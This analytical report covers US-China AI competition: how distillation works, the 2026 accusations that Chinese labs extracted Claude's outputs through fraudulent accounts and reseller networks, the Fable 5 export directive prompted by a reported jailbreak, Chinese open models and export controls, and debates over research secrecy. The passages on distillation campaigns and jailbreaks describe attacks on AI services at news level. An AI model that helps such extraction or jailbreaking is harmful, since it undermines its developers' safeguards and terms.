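Developers can also learn from a model whose weights and design are secret. In distillation, they train one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for recognising images and speech. In their version, the student learned to match all of the teacher's probabilities. For a photograph of a dog, the teacher might give "dog" a probability of 90 per cent, "wolf" 9 per cent and "cat" 1 per cent. The student can learn from the smaller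 probabilities that this dog looks more like a wolf than a cat, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

Companies that sell access to language models usually return only text, so developers use a simpler method:

1. They choose a skill, such as fixing faulty computer code, and prepare thousands of questions that require it.
2. They send the questions to the teacher, usually through its API, the interface that lets a customer's software use the model automatically.
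3. They discard poor answers, for instance by running the code to see if it works.
4. They train the student on the rest. For each word of a stored answer, the student calculates a probability, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to raise it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a word rated at 10 per cent costs about 2.3 and one rated at 50 per cent about 0.7.
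5. They test the student, see where it is still weak and go back for more answers.

If this works, the student can also handle similar questions that the teacher was never asked. The teacher can also grade the student's own answers. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Chinese researchers have described some of this openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's own researchers described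 using OpenAI models in April 2025 to write and refine training material in other languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach was appealing because a team short of computing power could pay for an expensive answer once and use it repeatedly.

The student's developers must themselves supply a model that is already fairly capable, chips to train it on, and a way to tell good answers from bad. Helen Toner, who runs CSET and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told senators in April that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, but that nobody can use it to steal a whole model (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

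Distillation resembles the Soviet copying of Western chips and computers, and it may have a similar drawback. The researchers in Shanghai warned that developers who rely on it too much may come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

An American company can decline to publish a paper explaining a method, but withholding research does not prevent distillation, which uses answers that the company sells to the public. Some of these answers also end up on public web pages, where anyone gathering training data may collect them without an account.

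Distillation is not illegal in itself, and American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to its model, Claude, in China. A Chinese company that gets in through false accounts is acting more like the traders who bought embargoed computers on false papers than like VINITI, which subscribed to journals. The traders broke export laws, though, whereas Toner describes the distillers' conduct as a breach of contract.

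### The accusations of February 2026

DeepSeek was the first developer to come under suspicion. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people thought to be linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. After DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

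DeepSeek's researchers denied part of this when *Nature* published their paper on R1 that September. They told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the model it was built on had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained text written by other AI systems.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and hidden their access by going through third parties. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. Anthropic published the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), in which it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

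| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | reasoning; marking answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | using software tools; coding; data analysis; computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | coding; coordinating tools |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Even a share that small can still matter, because the Shanghai team had used fewer than 11,000 examples and one of DeepSeek's techniques targeted unusually valuable material. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which gave the company worked solutions to train on as well as answers.

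Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular laboratories using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

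This evidence is fairly specific, and it fits what OpenAI and Google reported. But the accusers hold most of it, and they compete with the accused. Anthropic also supports controls on chip exports and argued for them in the same post. None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

### Washington's charges and Beijing's replies

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote to federal agencies that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he alleged that they used jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He promised to share information with American companies and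 to look for ways to punish those responsible.

The next day, China's foreign ministry called the claims groundless and said they smeared the achievements of Chinese industry (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treated the memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, which it attributed to American unease at China's progress.

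American and Chinese officials discussed the subject in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of the collecting might be intellectual property theft. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not resolve the complaint about false accounts.

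Later that month China's commerce ministry countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). American developers do use Chinese work. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, and O'Brien notes that the company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, acknowledged using one from Moonshot. But Moonshot had released that model for others to build on, so Cursor is a poor comparison for what Anthropic alleged.

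The American government made its strongest statement on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic had accused, and wrote that all six had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a weaker charge than government direction, and the agencies described nothing like the VPK's numbered requirements.

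The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek had used distillation to train R1, which is hard to reconcile with what its researchers told *Nature*. Readers can't tell who is right from the two statements alone. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and DeepSeek had an obvious reason to deny using distillation.

### Hired staff and stolen files

Companies leave some of their best methods unpublished. Toner calls these "algorithmic secrets", a term that covers model designs, training recipes, practical know-how and new research ideas. Such a secret may be only a sentence or two long, so an engineer can take it to a new employer without copying a file. One remark about which training method failed could save a competitor months.

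Chinese companies have hired senior people from American laboratories. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, recruited Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist that December. Such moves are public and generally legal. The knowledge these recruits pass on is almost impossible to document, and much of it is skill they are entitled to use. The new employer still has to supply the chips, the data and a team that can act on their advice.

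DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can do very well without many such recruits. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

Theft can transfer more than any other channel. Someone who stole a leading model's weights would immediately have its full abilities and could modify it freely, needing only the chips to run it. Toner thinks the weights probably take up several terabytes, so smuggling them out of a company's network would be awkward but possible.

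None of the three thefts that Toner describes involved a model's weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it developed its technology. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. Toner does not attribute that theft to China.

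The third case does have a clear Chinese connection. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who had worked at Google, of taking large amounts of confidential information in 2022 and 2023. Ding was the first person convicted of economic espionage over AI. Much of the material concerned Google's AI chips. Anyone who receives a chip design still needs a factory that can make it, and nearly all such factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan. The conviction does not establish that anyone built a chip from the files.

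Spies try to avoid detection, so three known cases are little evidence of how many thefts there have been. Distillation is easier to count because every query passes through the servers of the company whose model is being copied.

### How much distillation explains

American officials disagree with outside specialists about how much distillation matters. The NSA, CISA and FBI called it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main factor, and told senators that policy should not assume Chinese advances come from theft alone.

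DeepSeek reported training V3, the model R1 was built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens. If the "billions of tokens" that all six companies extracted came to 15 billion, they would equal about a thousandth of that total. Distilled answers therefore cannot have supplied more than a tiny share of V3's basic training. But developers finish a model on much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples, and good answers to hard problems can matter a great deal at that stage, much as a few of the Stasi's reports did for East German industry.

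Chinese laboratories have also made discoveries of their own. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced a way to compress the information that a transformer keeps in memory while it writes, which makes the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek could not have learned this from another model's answers, because answers do not reveal how a model manages its memory. Distillation is therefore probably a poor explanation when a Chinese model becomes cheaper to run, unless the developers made a smaller model. It is a better explanation for a sudden improvement in coding a few months after a distillation campaign aimed at coding.

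The evidence so far supports Toner's view more than the agencies'. Distillation clearly helped, since companies would hardly have put this much effort into it otherwise, but no one has published a measurement of how much it helped. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours tough measures against the laboratories, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one of them.

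### What the gap can and cannot show

Estimates of the American lead vary, partly because people measure different things. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI compares performance, and in the spring of 2026 it judged that the gap between the two countries' best models had "effectively closed". Others measure how long Chinese developers take to match an American model, which has averaged about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. In June, Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

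These figures are less contradictory than they look. If both countries' models score close to the maximum on a test, their scores will be nearly equal even if one country reached that level half a year earlier. The estimates are a few months old, and American companies have since released stronger models. The estimates also exclude models that companies keep for their own use. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese laboratories might well have very good private models too.

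We can't infer from a lag of about seven months which channel mattered. A laboratory that only distilled other companies' models would always be somewhat behind, because it could not start until those models were on sale. But a laboratory that did all its own research with far fewer chips would probably be behind too. The United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025. That comparison is imprecise, because Chinese companies also use data centres in Southeast Asia, and an American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

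If the gap narrows, the cause may be better Chinese research, more distillation, more smuggled chips or slower American progress. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare progress across skills rather than countries. If the American companies shared their logs, researchers could run a test like the one Glitz and Meyersson ran on the Stasi's reports, checking whether Chinese models improved most in the skills for which their makers had just collected answers from American models. The test would still have to account for laboratories collecting answers in the areas they are already working hardest on.

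### Blocking accounts and sharing data

American companies have tried to stop distillation by finding the accounts behind it. They can rarely spot a distiller from a single question, but thousands of variations on that question from linked accounts look suspicious. Anthropic has built software to look for such patterns, tightened its checks on the kinds of account that distillers exploited most, and begun work on making Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers.

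The distillers respond by buying access from resellers, who spread the questions across networks of fake accounts and replace any account the company bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillers' questions with those of unrelated customers. Toner pointed out that a company that blocks more aggressively will also shut out more legitimate users. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

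Companies can find more of these networks by sharing information, since the same reseller may use several American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing by April, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Their lawyers have limited how much they share, because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Toner and Just Security both want the Justice Department to state that companies may share this kind of security data.

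The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill in April that would require the government to list companies that extract American models' abilities and would allow sanctions against them. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the administration's own plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Sanctions might work better, but they would create legal trouble for American companies whose products run on those laboratories' open models.

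### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5

The US government has shown that it can cut off access to a model completely. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The government was applying an old rule on sharing technical data with foreigners to a widely used commercial product. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

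The letter ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. It said it had seen a demonstration of the method being used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. As far as anyone outside the government knows, the directive had nothing to do with distillation.

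Lutnick withdrew the directive on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which states that Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export the models or to let foreign nationals in the United States use them. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

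An order like this would stop distillation of the models it covered, but only by stopping all other use of them. Chinese laboratories were already barred from Claude and were using it through resellers. A ban on foreign users would add little unless Anthropic could tell who was behind each account, and the fact that it switched off the models for all customers suggests that it could not tell quickly. Customers in allied countries lost access overnight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, written while the ban was in force, warned that such episodes would encourage other countries to rely more on open models, of which Alibaba's were the most downloaded.

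## China's open models and Beijing's own limits on sharing, 2023–2026

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could download a fairly strong Chinese model instead. Z.ai released a new one the next day, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. With some exceptions, the leading Chinese developers publish details of their models along with the weights, as USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models secret and do not offer them in China. Fortune (2026) reported in June that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as models the two American companies had released in February and March. DeepSeek said it was three to six months behind the leaders.

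In AI, companies in a closed state publish much of what their American competitors keep secret. Americans use this work, as Lockheed's engineers used Ufimtsev's book.

### What DeepSeek published in January 2025

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek put online R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had sold a similar model, o1, since September 2024, but hid the full reasoning from customers and described the training only in general terms. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and resell them, and published a paper on the method.

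DeepSeek's engineers trained the model by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, typically 16. The program gives each right answer 1 point and each wrong one 0, apart from a separate reward for correct formatting. It then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program then makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. This method doesn't need the second large model that earlier methods usually used to estimate how well an answer was going.

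An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without first studying worked examples of reasoning. Its success rate on the 2024 problems from an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Companies often keep failed approaches to themselves, but the engineers described two: grading every step of the reasoning, and searching through possible steps as a chess program does.

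DeepSeek did not release its training data or training code. Within days Hugging Face, the American company whose website hosts most open models, started a public project to recreate both. A group at Berkeley led by Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student, trained a small Alibaba model on a number puzzle for about $30, and the model learned to check and revise its own attempts. DeepSeek's basic method therefore worked for outsiders, at least on a puzzle much easier than competition mathematics.

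Matching DeepSeek's results was harder, even for a skilled team, because its paper, though detailed, left out important know-how. In March 2025 researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported trying the published method on an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. They scored 30 per cent on the competition problems, more than a third below the 47 per cent DeepSeek had reported with a model of the same size. They reached 50 per cent only after making several changes of their own. One was to drop any problem for which the answers in a group were all right or all wrong, since every score then equals the average and the model learns nothing.

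OpenAI probably learned little from R1. Mark Chen, who led research there, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. If he was right, OpenAI's secrecy protected those ideas for about four months after o1 went on sale, though DeepSeek was helped by knowing that such a model was possible. University researchers and smaller companies had more to gain from R1, since they lacked both OpenAI's methods and the money to look for them.

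### How Americans use Chinese models

Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers within ten days of its release, although its own researchers suspected people linked to DeepSeek of taking OpenAI's outputs. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions it had avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the new weights. Stanford researchers got good results in mathematics by training an Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning examples from a Google model. DeepSeek had released two of Meta's Llama models after training them on R1's answers, so some of Meta's work came back to the United States with Chinese training added.

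Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Forkast, a trade news site, cites a Hugging Face report from spring 2026 that put the Chinese share of downloads at about 41 per cent. Download counts are only a rough measure of how much models are used, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a tiny model counts as much as a huge one.

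### Closed databases and restricted travel

Other Chinese sources became harder to reach in the same years. In March 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, told universities abroad that it would suspend access to dissertations, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and census data from 1 April. It cited new rules on sending data out of the country. Foreign readers kept access to its journals, but losing the dissertations mattered because they often describe methods at greater length than a journal allows.

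That spring some foreign customers of Wind, a Chinese data company, also lost access to business records, including company ownership records. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were reacting partly to American think tanks, among them CSET, that had used public Chinese data to study sensitive subjects. The officials had apparently noticed how much a foreigner could learn by combining harmless records, a concern the Pentagon had in the 1980s.

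Chinese developers were publishing theory and giving away finished models while officials restricted information about who was working on what. A foreign analyst who downloads DeepSeek's latest model may still struggle to find out which companies supply the Chinese army. The restrictions would also hamper the monitoring centre that CSET wants the United States to build.

Chinese authorities have also discouraged personal contact. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say whom they had met when they returned. The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on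 unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people stayed home.

The government also stopped the sale of Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to *Paobuliao le*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (Rong, 2026). Chinese regulators began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026.

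### Xi's speech and the ministry's talks

By then Chinese legal scholars were debating controls on the models themselves. At a roundtable held by a court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open-source technology. The most advanced technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally keep anything vital to national security closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

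In early July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that the options went as far as barring public release, and that officials raised the idea of treating the leaking or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 in a ranking of how well models code website interfaces. On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure. The ministry's talks did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights ten days later.

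Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He disagrees with some commentators who concluded that Xi had settled the matter in favour of open weights. Webster points out that Xi made four recommendations, and that security and control came second, after openness. Xi's phrase about open source also goes back to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed.

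### The October 2026 draft controls

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export. Officials have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. When they added battery manufacturing methods in July 2025, CSET took this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). The proposed AI additions are harder to interpret that way, because Chinese developers say they are behind.

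A large model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Some chip designs and methods of finding software flaws are also on the list. The ministries treat some ways of sharing AI technology very differently from others.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
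|---|---|
| Share technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Exempt |
| Release other listed AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, if the technology is only restricted |
| Let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Install a restricted model on computers abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence possible on the company's own cloud |
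| Export the core technology of a model trained on the state's "core data" | Banned |

The 2026 announcement by China's commerce ministry exempts published models, and a ministry spokesperson explained the licences to reporters the same day. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions are exempt. So is DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is smaller but ranks in the top ten. Rong notes that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the size limit but is not exempt, because Baidu never published it.

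Moonshot would need a licence to publish a K3 successor of the same size. The spokesperson promised that companies could generally export such a model as soon as they had reported the release. Officials would still learn of each release in advance, and they could later make the licence harder to get. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the outflow, though it is not doing so.

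The ministry did not explain, in its announcement or its spokesperson's answers, how it would treat the first paper on a listed technique. The exemption covers what is already public, so a new finding may be most exposed to the controls just before publication, as it was under American export rules in the 1980s. The draft would not prevent distillation, because foreigners could still query Chinese models through an API. The American directive on Fable 5 had cut off that kind of access.

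The ministry took comments until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and the government does not appear to have published a final list by early December. Meanwhile, companies must register with the ministry before they sell or license any of the 40 technologies abroad, or let a foreign buyer take over a company that owns one.

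### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) estimates that training a leading open model costs about $200 million, so companies need a reason to give one away. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company had kept its main model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after seeing how famous R1 made DeepSeek. Li also thought a Chinese company had to release its models openly to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API". Customers who run the weights on their own computers don't have to send their data to China.

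Openness also helps companies recruit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company lost nothing by publishing and that engineers took pride in seeing others build on their work. Webster adds that attention helps start-ups find investors.

Chinese companies also have fewer chips than American ones. Liang reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. The Federal Reserve's earlier figures imply nearly 20 per cent. On either estimate, a start-up will struggle to train its next model and serve millions of users at once. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own chips. Chinese chip makers can also adapt their products to the model, which helps them compete with the American company Nvidia.

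The Chinese state has its own reasons for supporting open models. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run an open model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. Chinese models also win goodwill in poorer countries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission does not settle whether openness is a strategy China prefers or an adaptation to its circumstances.

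ByteDance receives the same official encouragement as Moonshot but keeps its main models closed, so state policy alone does not explain what each company publishes. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba, a large cloud provider that can serve users itself, sold its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through an API. It then published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but sought a share of the revenue from outside companies that run it. These choices suggest that companies publish when it suits their business and that the government has so far allowed it.

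### Forecasts that the openness will end

Ryan Fedasiuk, one of the researchers who studied the science diplomats' wish lists, wrote on 1 October in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026) that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Commercial pressures support this forecast. Z.ai and MiniMax now have public shareholders who want profits, as the Taipei Times (2026) pointed out in April, and ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* expresses doubt that the state would spend billions to keep open models going.

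Webster also thinks companies may close their models for business reasons but is less sure that the government will force them to. He doubts that officials fear what dissidents could do with open models, because the state already watches Chinese networks closely. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might persuade officials to intervene, though they could require safeguards instead of banning releases. Since Chinese models trail American ones, officials may expect any new danger to appear in the United States first, which would give them time to react. The Strategist reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks openness has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to drop it.

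The October draft fits Webster's view that the government is undecided better than the view that it has decided to end open releases. Officials who wanted to end them would hardly have offered them automatic licences. But if the ministries adopt the draft, they will have a procedure for holding back a particular model, which is all they would need for Fedasiuk's forecast to come true.

### American proposals against Chinese open models

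Washington has also been considering limits on open models. By July 2026 the proposals under discussion included banning them by country of origin and requiring labels that name the country, according to Cheung and Wang. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open weights, which a developer cannot recall or update after release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although the government had not yet set detailed safety standards for either. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain commercially from limits on open competitors, but that does not refute their safety argument, which applies to American open models too.

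A ban would do little to stop Chinese laboratories from learning from American ones. It would mainly affect American researchers and start-ups, who can examine and modify an open model in ways that a closed model's owner does not allow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Americans could still read DeepSeek's papers, but an experiment like the one at Berkeley, which started from Alibaba's weights, would need a different model.

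## Should AI research be published less? Arguments and evidence, 2019–2026

American laboratories once published about as freely as DeepSeek does now. The first famous exception came in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. It published a paper and a small version straight away, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

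By then two master's students at Brown University had built and released their own copy (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). They wanted to prove that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make OpenAI's caution pointless. They released their copy in August, so the caution had kept a model of that size out of public hands for about six months. But the students could work from OpenAI's published paper, which described its method.

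OpenAI later became more secretive about methods too. In 2020 it described GPT-3 in a detailed paper but sold access through an API instead of releasing the weights. Its report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety but did not say how much each had influenced the decision. Two months later The Washington Post reported that Google had told its researchers to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products.

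Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules again in 2025. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI, and quotes a DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. The Financial Times had seven current and former DeepMind scientists as sources, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

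### Secrecy from competitors and secrecy from China

A company that hides a method from its competitors also hides it from China, so it is easy to mistake a commercial motive for a security one. The details of a policy often help to tell them apart. A rule written for national security would shut out foreign laboratories and let trusted American ones read the work. DeepMind's reported embargo shut out everyone for the same six months, whatever a paper might have been worth to a foreign army. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That protects Google's reputation and has no obvious security purpose. (DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is less clear-cut, because attackers might have used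 it.)

OpenAI's decision in 2019 looks more like a security measure. It had no text-writing product to protect, and it gave competitors the method.

Google's secrecy did not give it a lasting lead. Its Gemini 3 model beat all its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 the company's models were no longer competitive with the best American ones on tests of intelligence and coding, Fortune (2026) reported, and some open Chinese models had passed them too. The publication rules may have had nothing to do with this, because Google was changing much else at DeepMind in the same period. For example, it reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that led to a Nobel Prize, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

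### What the government could forbid

A company may keep its methods secret for any reason and for as long as it likes, but the US government has much less power to stop it from publishing them. The government's powers to classify research and keep inventions secret would rarely apply to work that an AI developer pays for itself and does not try to patent. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain facts about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone discovers them, but Congress has passed nothing similar for AI.

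If Congress restricted the publication of AI research, the law would face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act to block *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb for some months, but the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled.

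Courts have had more trouble with computer code, which both expresses ideas and performs tasks. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export licence. An appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was protected speech and that the licensing rule was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rule before they did. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

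A paper that explains a training method would probably get strong protection under these rulings. Model weights are harder to classify. They are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, which makes them more like the DVD program, but no appeals court appears to have decided the question. The Biden administration avoided it in January 2025, when it issued an export rule on the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

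The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 restricted access to a commercial product, so it is a poor precedent for blocking the publication of a paper. But it showed how quickly a company may obey an order without challenging it in court. Officials can also keep research secret by agreement, as the NSA did with cryptographers in the 1980s, or by making secrecy a condition of a contract.

### Withholding algorithmic secrets

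Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought methods were as important as chips. If a new method lets a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a rival that learns the method benefits about as much as it would from having ten times as many chips, and American controls on chip exports become much less effective. He expected laboratories to work out the methods for human-level AI within a few years, and thought their security was so weak that China could easily steal those methods. He cited Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement as one precedent for secrecy.

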